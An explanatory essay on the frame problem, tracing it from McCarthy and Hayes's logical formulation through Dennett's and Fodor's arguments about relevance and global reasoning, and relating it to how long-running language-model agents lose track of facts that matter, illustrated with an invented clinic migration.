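# Fodor's frame problem and how long-running AI agents decide what is relevant

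## What is the frame problem?

The frame problem in artificial intelligence was originally the logical problem of how to describe what an action changes without also listing everything it leaves alone. Two computer scientists, John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, named it in 1969. Philosophers of mind later used the name for the broader question of how a person or a machine finds the few facts that matter to what it is doing among the enormous number it has. The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that no known kind of computation explains how a mind does this.

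The question is now also practical, because AI systems built on language models work for hours or days on a single task, and each step depends on a small part of what they have read and done. These systems work quite differently from the machines that McCarthy, Hayes and Fodor had in mind, so it is not obvious whether their successes and failures are evidence for Fodor's argument, against it, or neither.

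### The problem in logic

Many early AI researchers hoped to build machines that would plan by logical deduction. A programmer would write logical formulas for facts about the world and the effects of each available action, and the program would deduce which sequence of actions leads to the goal. McCarthy and Hayes used a notation for this called the situation calculus. Jarek Gryz's *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* (2013) describes its ingredients as situations, which are snapshots of the world at a moment; fluents, which are facts that can change between situations; and actions, which lead from one situation to another.

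The frame problem appeared even in very small examples. McCarthy and Hayes tried to prove that someone who looks up a telephone number and dials it will end up in a conversation. The proof failed until they added the premise that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking in the phone book.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Frame Problem* has a cleaner case, with one formula for painting and one for moving:

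- After Paint(x, c), Colour(x, c) holds.
- After Move(x, p), Position(x, p) holds.

Suppose that object A is red and in the house. Somebody paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that A is now blue and in the garden, but only its position follows from the two formulas. In classical logic, a conclusion follows only if it is true in every case where the premises are true. Both formulas are true in a world where objects turn green whenever somebody moves them, because the formula for moving contains nothing about colour. Unless the premises rule out that world, "A is blue" does not follow from them.

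The obvious repair is to rule such worlds out one at a time, with formulas that describe what each action does not do. McCarthy and Hayes's successors call these formulas frame axioms. The example needs two:

- If Colour(x, c) holds before Move(x, p), it still holds afterwards.
- If Position(x, p) holds before Paint(x, c), it still holds afterwards.

With these in place the proof goes through. The cost becomes clear when the world grows. Most actions leave most properties alone, so a domain with M actions and N properties needs almost M × N frame axioms. A modest domain of 100 actions and 1,000 properties needs almost 100,000. ("Almost", because a pair in which the action does change the property needs a formula for the change instead. If every action changed five properties, 99,500 frame axioms would remain.)

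There is no simple way to avoid writing a separate axiom for each action and each property it leaves unchanged. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), points out that the colour blue alone requires one axiom for moving a thing, another for picking it up, another for giving it away, and so on for every other action. A general axiom that blue things stay blue would be false, because people sometimes paint them red. Gryz adds that searching through so many axioms would badly slow any program, and that people clearly don't do this. Nobody who picks up a toy block stops to note that its distance from the Sun is the same as before. The axioms are also fragile. A robot that wants to lift block B off block A and then put A on block C needs an axiom that C stays clear when B is lifted. That axiom is false in a room where lifting B sends another block tumbling onto C.

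### The law of inertia

The planner needs one general rule in place of the 100,000 particular ones: assume that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. AI researchers call this the common sense law of inertia, and the logical frame problem amounts to stating it formally.

Classical logic cannot express the law of inertia, because classical logic is monotonic, meaning that adding premises never removes a conclusion. The law sometimes requires removing one. For example, it implies that A is still blue after being moved to the garden, but if we then learn that whoever moved A dropped it into a pot of red paint, we have to withdraw that conclusion. A programmer could try to write every exception into the law beforehand, but the list of exceptions is endless.

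Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an old conclusion. Raymond Reiter's default logic of 1980 is among the best known. In that system the law of inertia fits on one line, which Gryz gives in roughly this form:

Holds(f, s) : Holds(f, Result(a, s)) / Holds(f, Result(a, s))

The reasoner must already have established the part before the colon, that fact f holds in situation s. The part between the colon and the stroke, that f still holds in the situation that results from action a, must be consistent with everything else the reasoner accepts. If both conditions are met, the reasoner may conclude the part after the stroke, that f still holds. For the painted object, f is "A is blue" and a is the move to the garden. Nothing contradicts A's still being blue, so the reasoner may conclude that it is. Once the story includes the pot of red paint,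 the consistency condition fails and the rule no longer applies.

For some years this answer was incomplete. In the 1980s Steve Hanks and Drew McDermott published a counterexample known as the Yale shooting problem. Someone loads a gun, waits a while and then fires it at a man called Fred. By inertia, the gun should stay loaded during the wait and Fred should stay alive, but both cannot be true. The common-sense choice is to give up the assumption about Fred. The logics of the time equally supported a second story, in which the gun somehow unloads itself during the wait and Fred survives, because each story violates only one default assumption. *Frame Problem* (Eric Lormand, 1998) reports two ways of breaking the tie. One keeps the assumption about the gun because the wait comes before the shot. The other gives up whichever assumption there is some reason to doubt. The shot is a reason to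 doubt that Fred is alive, but waiting is no reason to doubt that the gun is loaded.

Most people who write about the logical frame problem now regard it as solved, with some reservations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it "more-or-less solved", although a full solution must also handle simultaneous actions, uncertain outcomes, continuous change and indirect effects. Vladimir Lifschitz recounts in *The Dramatic True Story of the Frame Default* (2015) that Reiter's rule remained untested and suspect for years, until work in two seemingly unrelated areas of computer science vindicated it and made it the basis of important applications. In 1991, Reiter proposed another approach that stays within classical logic. Lormand notes that it requires some very bold assumptions, for example that one knows every possible cause of a given kind of effect.

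Gryz doubts that the problem has been solved, because the thinking machines it was supposedly preventing have not appeared. He suspects that researchers lost faith in logic and moved on. Perhaps many did, but the absence of these machines is weak evidence against the solution. A notation can be adequate for stating the law of inertia even if nobody manages to use it to describe enough of the world for a robot to behave sensibly. William Seager, in *Frame Problems, Emotions and Axiological Projectivism*, accepts that the logical problem is solved but says that producing such descriptions is exceedingly difficult.

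### How philosophers widened the problem

In 1983, Fodor asked how a robot's program could determine which beliefs the robot should reconsider once it has started on a course of action. His question has little to do with formulas and would remain even if nobody had ever tried to plan actions by logical proof.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains the frame problem with a robot that makes tea. The robot represents the world as a large database of sentences about the location of the cup, the temperature of the room, the position of its own arms, the date, the colour of the teapot and countless other things. When it takes the cup out of the cupboard, the sentence about the cup's location becomes false and needs revision, while the temperature and the teapot have not changed. If a spoon was resting in the cup, the sentence about the spoon's location is now false too, although the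 robot did nothing to the spoon directly.

To find that sentence, the robot could test each entry in its database against what it has just done. This would work with a few hundred entries, but if the robot knew anything close to what a person knows, it would face an enormous search every time it turned a motor.

Most AI programs of the period used what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, after the advice to let sleeping dogs lie. The program updates the entries for things that the action is known to alter and does not check the rest. Seager treats this as another name for the law of inertia. The two are related, but the law is a principle about what one may conclude, while the strategy is a way of saving work. In the tea-cup case, the robot updates only the location of the cup and the contents of the cupboard. It does not check for a spoon, because its goal did not involve one. If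 a spoon left the cupboard with the cup, the database still places it in the cupboard, and the strategy includes no step that would reveal the error.

Dennett illustrated the dilemma with a story about three robots. The first, R1, has to rescue its spare battery from a room that also contains a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out. The bomb is on the wagon too. R1 had that information but did not infer that the bomb would come out with the battery. Its designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of its plans before it acts. When the bomb goes off, R1D1 has just proved that pulling out the wagon will not change the colour of the walls. The third robot, R2D1, labels implications as relevant or irrelevant. It stands outside the door, adding thousands of irrelevant implications to a list of things to ignore, until it too is blown up.

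R2D1's failure is the most instructive of the three. Sorting facts into relevant and irrelevant requires examining each one, which is what the sorting was meant to avoid. In Dennett's view, the designers need a system that actually ignores most of what it knows and works from a well-chosen part, without searching the whole to find that part. He adds that people are far from perfect at this. They overlook foreseeable obstacles when they carry a piano upstairs, and they get by partly by checking their progress along the way. The puzzle is how they do as well as they do in the time available.

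What is relevant depends on the task and the surroundings, so the designers also can't solve the problem by attaching a fixed list of relevant facts to each action. When a robot takes the cup out of the cupboard, the important result is that tea can now go into the cup if the robot is making tea, but that the shelf underneath is now exposed if it is cleaning the cupboard. Gryz makes the same point by varying the bomb story. If the battery were on the floor, it would make no difference that the bomb was on the wagon. If the air outside the room were at −100°C, cold enough to freeze the bomb, pulling the wagon out would be safe, so the safety of the action would depend on a temperature that nobody had any reason to check.

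Several AI researchers resented philosophers' use of their term. According to Lormand, McDermott and Hayes both protested that the philosophers' questions had no connection with the original one, and Hayes wrote that "Fodor doesn't know the frame problem from a bunch of bananas". Dennett admitted that he had appropriated the term and apologised, but kept it for what Hayes had called "the whole pudding". The researchers were right at least that sharing the name risks confusion, because solving the problem in logic does not solve the philosophers' problems. Using three separate names avoids this confusion.

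| Name | The question | An example | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical frame problem | How can one state in logic what an action changes without listing everything it leaves unchanged? | Concluding that a blue object is still blue after somebody moves it | Largely solved |
| Relevance problem | How does a system find the information that bears on its present task without examining all it has? | Thinking of the spoon when moving the cup | Disputed |
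| Globality problem | Can local computation detect properties that a belief has only in relation to a whole body of beliefs? | Judging whether a new belief makes everything one believes simpler or more complicated | Disputed; Fodor answered no |

The globality problem is Fodor's own, and it assumes the classical computational theory of mind. On that theory, thinking is the manipulation of sentence-like mental symbols according to their form alone, much as a calculator works on numerals without regard to what anyone is counting. A symbol's form is local, meaning that it belongs to the symbol itself, whereas how well a belief fits with everything else a person believes depends on those other beliefs too. Fodor held that people settle what to believe partly by such global properties. He called the process "Quinean" for that reason, and "isotropic" because any belief may turn out to bear on any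 other. He concluded that classical computation could not explain this process.

Solving the relevance problem may not solve the globality problem. A machine might be very good at finding the facts that matter without refuting Fodor's claim, if it found them by some means other than manipulating sentence-like symbols according to their form. Given how current AI systems work, that possibility is no longer remote.

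### Agents built on language models

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developers train it on a vast amount of text instead of writing the kind of rules the tea-making robot would need. Training gradually adjusts a very large set of numbers inside the model until it produces good continuations.

An agent is a language model run in a loop. The model receives a goal and a description of the tools it may use, such as a file browser, an email account or a way to run programs. It produces text that specifies an action. Software carries out the action and adds the result to the text. The model then processes the longer text and produces the next action. The loop repeats until the model signals that the work is finished or somebody stops it. A long task may involve thousands of rounds.

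Information can reach the model's next step from three places. The first is the weights, the numbers fixed in training, which hold the model's general knowledge of the world and usually do not change while the agent works. The second is the context window, the limited stretch of text that the model can take into account at one step. It contains the instructions, recent actions and their results. When the text outgrows the window, the software often replaces the older part with a shorter summary, which is called compaction. The third is external memory, which consists of files, notes and databases outside the window that the agent can search or reread. A note in external memory can affect the next step only after the agent fetches it into the window.

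A long-running AI agent does its everyday work without frame axioms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar point about researchers in other fields that do without symbolic representations, such as some branches of robotics: the logical frame problem plays no part in their daily work. But the agent still faces the relevance problem. It may have accumulated far more text than fits in its context window, and even within the window, most of the text will have no bearing on the current step.

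In an invented example, a medical clinic gives an agent four days to move its appointments from an old computer system to new software. On the first day, the agent reads in the clinic's documents that some patients get their appointment reminders by letter. This doesn't affect that day's work, which is copying names and dates. By the third day, the appointments are in the new software, and the agent switches off the old system, which also printed the letters.

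The letters are like the spoon in that nobody asked the agent to do anything about them, yet they stop when it switches off the old system. The model's weights may well contain the general knowledge that clinics send reminders and that old office systems often do more than one job, but they cannot contain the fact that this clinic has patients who rely on the post. The agent had that fact in its context window on day one. By day three, the fact may still be there beneath a lot of later text, it may have been dropped from a summary, or it may be in a file that the agent has no particular reason to open before the switch-off.

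## Why did Fodor hold that any belief can bear on any other?

The clinic's agent read on the first day that some patients get their reminders by letter, and nothing indicated then that this would matter on the third day. Fodor thought that human beliefs are generally like this. Nobody can list in advance which beliefs will bear on a question, because almost any belief might, depending on what else the person believes. He argued for this in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), which is mostly about perception and language. It turns to thinking only towards the end, and its conclusions there depend on a contrast with perception.

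### Perception and encapsulation

Fodor's *Precis of The Modularity of Mind* (1985) contrasts a reflex with a chess move. If a friend jabs a finger close to your eye, you blink, even if you are certain that this friend would never hurt you. But a chess move depends on what the player believes about the position and the opponent's plans, and on whether the player is trying to win, trying to lose or just fooling around.

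Perception resembles the chess move in one respect. The light that reaches the eye does not settle what is out there, since a small object nearby and a large one far away can cast the same image. The visual system has to use information of its own to infer what is there. Many psychologists concluded that perception is a kind of thinking, and some went on to assume that anything a person knows can affect how things look. Fodor agreed that perception involves inference but rejected that assumption. Inferences need premises, but it doesn't follow that every belief is available as a premise. Perception might use none, some or all of a person's background information, and the need for inference rules out only the possibility that it uses none.

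The Müller-Lyer illusion suggests that visual perception can use only some of what a person believes. It consists of two horizontal lines of the same length. One ends in ordinary arrowheads, with barbs that fold back over the line, and the other ends in forks that open outwards. The forked line looks longer, even to someone who has measured both lines and knows they are equal. The belief that they are equal is directly relevant, yet it has no effect on the process that determines how they look. Wanting the illusion to go away has no effect either.

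Fodor's word for such a process is "encapsulated". He compared an encapsulated system, or module, to a special-purpose computer with its own database. It can use that database and current input from the senses, but not information held elsewhere in the mind. A module for understanding speech, for example, would contain the grammar and vocabulary of the language but none of the hearer's political opinions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) lists nine features that Fodor expected modules to have, including speed and automatic operation. Encapsulation is the most important of the nine and helps to explain several others, such as speed, because a system with little to consult can work quickly. Fodor also thought encapsulation helped animals survive, because an animal that saw what it expected or hoped to see would not live long.

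Critics have disputed how well sealed perception is. In one experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, listeners heard a sentence with the first sound of one word missing. They heard the word as "wheel" if the sentence went on to mention an axle and as "peel" if it mentioned an orange, so the meaning of the sentence apparently affected what they heard. The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion also varies between cultures, and some hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are almost immune to it. This suggests that the surroundings people grow up in affect how they see, but not that someone who learns the lines' true lengths will soon see them differently.

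When someone measures the lines with the ruler, the lines still look unequal, but the person immediately stops believing that they are. This change in belief is what matters most for Fodor's argument about thinking. A friend's word, a memory of a psychology lecture or a suspicion about the person who drew the figure can change the belief just as quickly.

### Two features of scientific reasoning

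Fodor called whatever processes settle what a person believes and decides to do "central systems". He admitted that psychologists know so little about them that it is hard even to say which ones there are. He therefore argued by analogy with how scientists confirm hypotheses, which philosophers had studied in more detail. In his view, scientific discovery is ordinary thinking "writ large", and it has two features that no encapsulated process could have.

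Scientific confirmation is, first, isotropic. Dietrich and Fields (1995) report in *The role of the frame problem in Fodor's modularity thesis* that this means the facts relevant to a scientific hypothesis may come from anywhere among the truths already established. Fodor's example was that "our botany constrains our astronomy".

Astronomers have in fact relied on botany to study the Sun. Particles from space that strike the atmosphere produce carbon-14, a radioactive form of carbon, which trees absorb and lock into that year's ring of wood. In 2012 researchers in Japan reported a sharp rise in carbon-14 between the cedar rings for the years 774 and 775. The leading explanation is a storm on the Sun far larger than any that astronomers have observed directly. This evidence of how violent the Sun can be depends on the botanical fact that cedars grow one ring a year. If a botanist showed that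 these trees had skipped several years, the rise might have been gradual, and astronomers would have to consider slower causes. Someone collecting facts relevant to the Sun would not have started with how cedars grow.

Fodor's other term, "Quinean", comes from the American philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who held that a person's beliefs form a single connected system. Confirmation is Quinean if the support for a hypothesis depends on properties of that whole system, such as its simplicity.

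Mars, for example, usually drifts eastwards against the stars, but about every two years it moves backwards for some weeks and then resumes its course. Astronomers who put the Earth at the centre of the universe could explain this by supposing that Mars travels on a small circle whose centre travels round the Earth. If the Earth goes round the Sun, as Copernicus proposed, Mars seems to move backwards whenever the Earth overtakes it on a faster inner orbit. Both accounts fit the observation. One reason to prefer Copernicus's is that a single assumption, that the Earth moves, explains the backward loops of all the planets, whereas the older theory needed a separate arrangement for each. An astronomer could recognise this advantage only by comparing the theories as wholes, not by making further observations of Mars.

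Reasoning can be isotropic without being Quinean. A detective might consider clues of every kind, from train timetables to the chemistry of ink, but weigh them one at a time and never ask which overall story is simplest.

### From science to everyday thought

With these definitions, the argument of the book's last part runs as follows:

1. Scientific confirmation is isotropic and Quinean.
2. People settle their everyday beliefs in much the same way as scientists confirm hypotheses.
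3. So everyday belief fixation is probably isotropic and Quinean too.
4. An encapsulated process can be neither. It cannot use a fact that is outside its database, and it has no access to the belief system as a whole.
5. So the central systems are not encapsulated.
6. The methods by which psychologists have come to understand perception and language work because those processes are encapsulated.
7. So these methods will not explain how people think.

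Step 4 follows from the definitions. Step 3 is only probable, because it relies on an analogy. Step 6 is a claim about how psychologists work. To understand a module, they can study what its database contains and how the module uses it, and ignore the rest of the mind. If any belief may bear on any other, thinking has no such limited stock of information to study. This supports a fairly modest version of step 7, that the methods that worked for perception will not work for thinking, but it doesn't show that nobody will find other methods.

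In *Holism Without Tears* (1989), the philosopher Ron McClamrock gives an everyday example of isotropy, in which the brand of your coffee could affect your vote. You discover that the coffee a friend bought you is brand X, which everyone knows decent people are boycotting. Your friend is therefore not so decent, and you should be warier of his arguments for voting Republican. Each step is ordinary, but no sensible list of facts relevant to an election would include a brand of coffee.

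In this part of the book, Fodor asks which beliefs a robot should reconsider. Dietrich and Fields explain the question's connection with science by distinguishing two points of view on the frame problem. McCarthy and Hayes took the point of view of a designer, who has to decide which formulas to write, while Fodor took that of the robot, which has to keep its own beliefs up to date. The robot faces the same problem as a scientist. Both have to find the information that bears on a new hypothesis and, if they accept it, the old beliefs that need to change.

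If belief fixation were encapsulated, designers could do much of this work in advance by giving the robot a fixed database for each kind of task. But if it is isotropic, any fact they leave out may turn out to matter, as the spoon did. Yet people revise their beliefs all day without much trouble, so Fodor inferred that human minds must somehow solve the problem. Dietrich and Fields note that by 1987 he was equating the frame problem with "the problem of how the cognitive mind works".

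Fodor did not expect anyone to explain global thinking soon. In his book he proposed "Fodor's First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", which McClamrock quotes: "the more global a cognitive process is, the less anybody understands it". Fodor also wrote that if someone asked why a digital computer should be able to simulate global thinking, "the answering silence would be deafening". McClamrock found this surprising from one of the firmest defenders of cognitive science, because it brought Fodor close to Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher known for his hostility to the field.

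Fodor also dismissed AI researchers' attempts to capture thinking in collections of scripts, plans and expert rules for particular situations, which he called "jumped-up habits". Seventeen years after the book, he had not changed his mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker reports in *So How Does the Mind Work?* (2005) that Fodor's advice in 2000 was to do nothing about abduction, the inference to the best explanation of the evidence, until somebody has a good idea, and to work on vision, speech and the parsing of sentences in the meantime.

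### Is one person's thinking like science?

Much of this depends on step 2, which likens everyday thought to science, and Pinker considers the comparison poor. Thousands of scientists work on a question, sometimes for centuries. They have mathematics and instruments, share their results, and reject false conclusions through experiment and mutual criticism. The histories they later write tend to leave out false starts such as cold fusion. An everyday inference, by contrast, takes one brain a few seconds, and psychologists observe it with all its mistakes. Pinker doubts that a typical person, alone and unprompted, would ever work out that a metal need not be solid, or that the backward movement of the planets complicates Earth-centred astronomy. If he is right, a theory of the individual mind does not have to explain how a person could reach such conclusions alone.

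Fodor had foreseen the objection and replied that it was "wildly implausible" that human minds had begun to work in a fundamentally different way only a few centuries ago, when modern science began. Pinker calls this a non sequitur. Pinker's own point was about the difference between one mind and a whole scientific community, which would exist even if the human brain had never changed.

The sentence is too short as a reply to Pinker, but the thought behind it is reasonable. A person, not a journal, had to think of looking for the Sun's history in a piece of cedar, and that person had the same kind of brain as everyone else. So individual minds can sometimes bring together facts from distant fields. It doesn't follow that they do so routinely, or that they could do it without the results that thousands of others had already sifted and published. The history of science is evidence of what people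 can manage occasionally, with a great deal of help, but Fodor needed a claim about how people normally settle what to believe.

Pinker also thinks that Fodor overrates how well people make decisions. In one of Fodor's examples, a person wondering whether to invest in potato futures hears that Jones recommends it. Fodor argues that a rule of thumb such as "do what Jones says" would not save the investor from having to consider everything he knows, because how far to trust Jones depends on what else he believes about Jones and the market. Pinker replies that this assumes people make such decisions reliably. He notes that investors who had recently lost money on internet companies had relied on brothers-in-law, confident-sounding strangers who telephoned, and glossy brochures, as one would expect if people go by a few cues that happen to be at hand.

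This is good evidence that people don't weigh evidence well, but it does not show that their thinking is encapsulated. A brother-in-law's opinion is not part of any fixed database for investment decisions. These investors were open to information from almost anywhere, but they used it badly. An encapsulated investor could not take in a warning about potato prices however clearly somebody put it, just as nobody can see the Müller-Lyer lines as equal even after measuring them.

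Human fallibility is a stronger objection to the claim that belief fixation is Quinean. If each new belief depended on the whole system of beliefs, a person's beliefs should be fairly consistent. In *Too little and too latent* (1985), a commentary published with Fodor's summary, the psychologist John Morton objected that he did not find in his own beliefs the integrity that Fodor seemed to find in his. Most people could probably say the same. Someone may know that coin tosses are independent and still feel, after five heads in a row, that tails is due.

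Philosophers have continued to debate Fodor's analogy between everyday thinking and scientific inference. In *Scientific Inference and Ordinary Cognition* (2014), Tim Fuller and Richard Samuels argue that Fodor conflated several claims about the holism of scientific inference, meaning its dependence on large bodies of belief rather than single facts. They say he made this mistake because he failed to distinguish between types of theory about how science works. They still think science may teach psychologists something about everyday thought, and they propose other links between the two that they consider more promising. Sheldon Chow replied in *Fodor on global cognition and scientific inference* (*Philosophical Psychology*, 2016). He defends the analogy as useful and says that Fuller and Samuels, among others, overlooked subtleties in Fodor's reasoning. He concludes that everyday thinking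 is like scientific inference, though not in precisely the way Fodor claimed.

An example helps in assessing the charge that Fodor runs two claims together. Evidence from botany can count for or against a hypothesis about the Sun. This is a claim about what would make the hypothesis reasonable, and it can be true even if no astronomer has ever considered botany. It is a different claim, and usually a false one, that astronomers consider botany before they accept a hypothesis about the Sun. Fodor's step from science to psychology requires something like this second claim, because his subject is the processes in people's heads, but the most familiar arguments for holism in science support only the first.

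### What remains without the analogy

At least three different claims could be behind the statement that everyday belief fixation is isotropic:

- **Any belief could matter.** No boundary drawn in advance will safely separate the beliefs that may bear on a question from those that cannot.
- **People consult a reasonable selection.** When they settle a question, they manage to consider a fair part of what is relevant to it.
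- **People consult everything.** Each new belief has to pass a check against all the others.

Fodor did not believe the last of these claims. He was impressed that people find relevant information without searching their whole memory. But he did hold more than the first claim. By 1987 he was writing that the central processor brings to bear "a nonarbitrary sample of the available and relevant evidence", which is a version of the second.

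Dietrich and Fields argue that no physical system, including a brain or a computer, could fit that description. People rarely know whether a piece of information is relevant until afterwards. If they could tell in advance, Dietrich and Fields say, they would already know which facts matter for curing AIDS or making high-temperature superconductors. Any real thinker has to start with a somewhat arbitrary part of what might be relevant. Erich Deise similarly argues in *Frame Problems, Fodor's Challenge, and Practical Reason* (2008) that Fodor relied on a standard of rationality that nobody could satisfy, and that this committed him to a false description of human minds. Deise would replace it with a standard that a thinker could at least in principle meet.

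How much this weakens Fodor's argument depends on what "nonarbitrary" means. If it means that the selection never leaves out anything important, Dietrich and Fields are surely right that people have no such ability, so there is nothing to explain. But a selection can be better than chance without being perfect. A doctor who asks a feverish patient about recent travel may miss the real cause, but her question isn't arbitrary. If "nonarbitrary" means only better than chance, people do have the ability, at least in familiar situations, and it still needs an explanation.

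None of these objections refutes the claim that any belief could matter, and the claim doesn't depend on the analogy with science. The coffee example is enough to support it, and so is the clinic example, where a remark about the post bears on when to switch off a computer. Pinker's observations about speed and error don't refute it either, since people who reason quickly and badly can still get their premises from anywhere.

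However, this claim doesn't support Fodor's pessimism on its own, as McClamrock shows with examples from perception. A listener who can't make out a slurred line in a Mick Jagger song hears the words clearly after reading the lyrics. Similarly, people who see only blotches in a certain picture will usually see a Dalmatian sniffing the ground once somebody tells them it is there. McClamrock suggests that an effect psychologists call priming could explain how general knowledge changes perception in these cases without refuting encapsulation. For example, people recognise the word "doctor" faster if they have just seen the word "nurse". Reading the lyrics may have a similar effect, by giving the hearing system a particular word to test against the sound. The system still uses only its own database and the input it receives, and it doesn't search the listener's memory.

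If that is right, almost any belief can affect what a person hears by leading them to expect a particular word, even though the hearing system itself remains largely encapsulated. McClamrock proposes, without claiming to have shown it, that thinking might work in a similar way, with limited processes that pass one another suggestions. On this view, one can accept that anything may bear on anything else and still expect scientists to explain the mind part by part. The proposal doesn't explain how the right suggestion reaches the right process at the right time. In the song example, the printed lyrics supplied the suggestion, but nobody reminds the clinic's agent about the letters just before it switches off the old system.

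The claim that belief fixation is Quinean depends more heavily on the analogy. The coffee example doesn't support it, because the reasoning follows a short chain of beliefs and doesn't involve the simplicity of the whole system. People do use simplicity in everyday life. Someone who finds a broken window and a football on the carpet will suspect the children next door, rather than suppose that a burglar broke the window and the ball got there some other way. But that judgement compares only two short explanations, and the person's beliefs about coffee or Mars play no part in it. Even the astronomers who compared two theories of the planets weighed far less than everything they believed. Fodor's 2000 book contains a further argument, based on the syntax of mental symbols, which, if it works, poses a problem for classical computation even in small cases like the broken window.

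## Does sensitivity to context show that thinking is not computation?

Fodor's argument from the syntax of mental symbols appears in *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). The argument is again about simplicity, but it doesn't rely on any likeness between everyday thought and science. When a person is planning a trip, the same new belief may upset one plan but not another. Fodor held that a process that responds only to the form of symbols could not produce this difference.

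Fodor was criticising a theory that he had done more than anyone to promote. In the introduction he calls the computational theory by far the best account of cognition, but says he had never thought it was more than part of the truth. His 1975 book *The Language of Thought* argued for the theory and ended with a chapter on the kind of thinking the theory could not explain. He was surprised that Pinker and others seemed to expect it to explain so much.

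### What "syntax" means for a mental symbol

On the classical theory, a person who believes that Gail is tall has a sentence with that meaning in the brain, in an inner code that need not resemble English. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* explains that some symbols in this code are simple and others are compounds of them. If G stands for "Gail is tall" and F for "Fred is funny", the compound "G and F" stands for both claims together. A machine can follow the rule that it may write down X whenever it has a sentence of the form "X and Y". To apply the rule, it only has to detect the "and" and whatever is to its left. The rule never leads from a true sentence to a false one, so a machine can reason correctly without access to what its symbols mean. Fodor credited this idea to Alan Turing, the mathematician who gave the first general account of computing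 machines, and defined a computation as "a causal process that is syntactically driven".

A symbol in a classical mind can affect what happens next only through its own features, much like a coin in a vending machine. Collins (2001), in *Fodor Encapsulated*, describes a machine that releases a can of cola for a 50p coin. The machine responds to the coin's size, shape and density, so a worthless disc that matched the coin in these respects would also release a can. It can't respond to the coin's value, which depends on laws and institutions outside the coin.

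These features include more than grammar. Ludwig and Schneider (2008) point out in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind* that "dog" and "tree" are both nouns, so a machine that registered only grammatical categories would treat beliefs about dogs and beliefs about trees alike. The syntax of a mental symbol therefore has to include whatever distinguishes it from other symbols, as well as the way its parts fit together. Fodor compared syntax to spelling, which can be seen without looking outside the word.

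Ludwig and Schneider explain why the classical theory can explain anything only if a symbol keeps the same syntax from one set of beliefs to another. Suppose that "there will be no wind tomorrow" had one form in the mind of somebody who plans to sail and another in the mind of somebody who plans to drive. Psychologists want generalisations that cover both people, for example that anyone who believes this will put off flying a kite. If the form of the belief changed with each person's other beliefs, no generalisation about forms would cover them both. A defender of the theory could not solve this by counting each form as a different belief, because two people with different plans would then hardly ever share a belief, and one person could not keep a belief while learning something new.

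### The plan to sail to Chicago

Fodor's example is the thought that there will be no wind tomorrow. It seriously complicates your plans if you intended to sail to Chicago, but not if you meant to fly, drive or walk there. The thought has the same syntax whichever plan you add it to. Fodor concluded that "the complexity of a thought is not intrinsic; it depends on the context".

He thought the same was true of several other properties that matter in reasoning. Clarke, in *The Mind Almost Works That Way*, quotes a passage from Fodor's *In Critical Condition* (1998), which says that relevance, strength, simplicity and centrality belong to whole belief systems and not to single sentences, and that there is no reason to think they are syntactic. The 2000 book tries to turn this lack of a reason into a proof. Ludwig and Schneider set it out in ten steps, which reduce to six:

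1. How much a belief complicates or simplifies a theory or plan makes a difference to what a person goes on to think.
2. Call whatever it is about a belief that determines this, for every theory one might add it to, the *simplicity* of the belief.
3. If the classical computational theory is true, a belief's simplicity must depend on its syntax, and so must stay the same from one context to another.
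4. If a belief's simplicity stays the same, then adding the belief must change the complexity of every theory by the same amount, which Fodor calls a "constant increment".
5. But the same belief complicates some theories a great deal and others hardly at all.
6. So the classical computational theory is false.

("Theory" here covers plans as well. Fodor uses the word for any collection of one or more propositions.)

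If the argument's first five steps are true, no discovery about the brain and no advance in programming could save the classical theory as an account of thinking in general. Fodor introduces the book more mildly, as a reading of forty years of successes and failures in cognitive science, but none of the steps mentions a failed experiment or program. Ludwig and Schneider therefore assess the argument as a proof, which fails if any of its premises is false.

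### Why the same sentence can have different effects

They reject step 4, and a very small program is enough to show what is wrong with it. The program holds a list of requirements for each plan:

- **Sailing to Chicago:** the boat is in the water; there is wind tomorrow; the harbour is open.
- **Driving to Chicago:** the car works; the road is open.

When somebody enters a new sentence, the program compares it with each requirement. If the sentence is "not" followed by that requirement, the program adds one to the plan's score. The sentence "not: there is wind tomorrow" scores 1 against the sailing plan and 0 against the driving plan.

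The sentence has the same form in both comparisons, and the program responds only to form. The scores differ because the lists differ. These scores would not change if someone consistently replaced each word with a meaningless string of letters.

Ludwig and Schneider describe the mistake as confusing what a belief contributes with the result of adding it. The belief contributes its syntax, which is the same everywhere, but the result also depends on the syntax of the other sentences present. In their example from physics, a gram of matter added to the Moon makes almost no difference to the Moon's size, but the same gram added to a star on the brink of collapse may make an enormous difference, even though its mass is the same in both cases.

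Ordinary rules of logic already work this way. Someone who believes A and "if A then B" can infer B, while someone who believes A and "if A then C" can infer C. The belief that A has the same form in both people but different consequences. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy restates Fodor's worry using the thought that it's raining, which may relieve a gardener during a dry spell but lead a hiker in the mountains to turn back. A classical machine could reproduce that difference with two rules, one combining "it's raining" with "the garden is dry" and the other combining it with "we are in the mountains". If step 4 ruled this out, it would rule out any inference from two premises, which is the kind of inference the classical theory explains best.

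Step 2 also creates a problem for Fodor, because it defines the simplicity of a belief as whatever determines the belief's effect on every theory one might add it to. To determine the effect on every theory, simplicity must be a property that the belief has regardless of which theory it is in. By Fodor's own definition, simplicity is therefore constant. But according to step 5 its effects vary, and step 4 rules out a constant property with varying effects. This is why Ludwig and Schneider call the argument self-defeating.

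That charge holds only if something fits the definition. Fodor seems never to have doubted that something does, but a definition can't guarantee this, as Ludwig and Schneider acknowledge when they discuss global properties in general. If Fodor gave up the assumption, he would no longer contradict himself, but he would still need a reason to believe step 4, and the program with the two lists is a counterexample to it.

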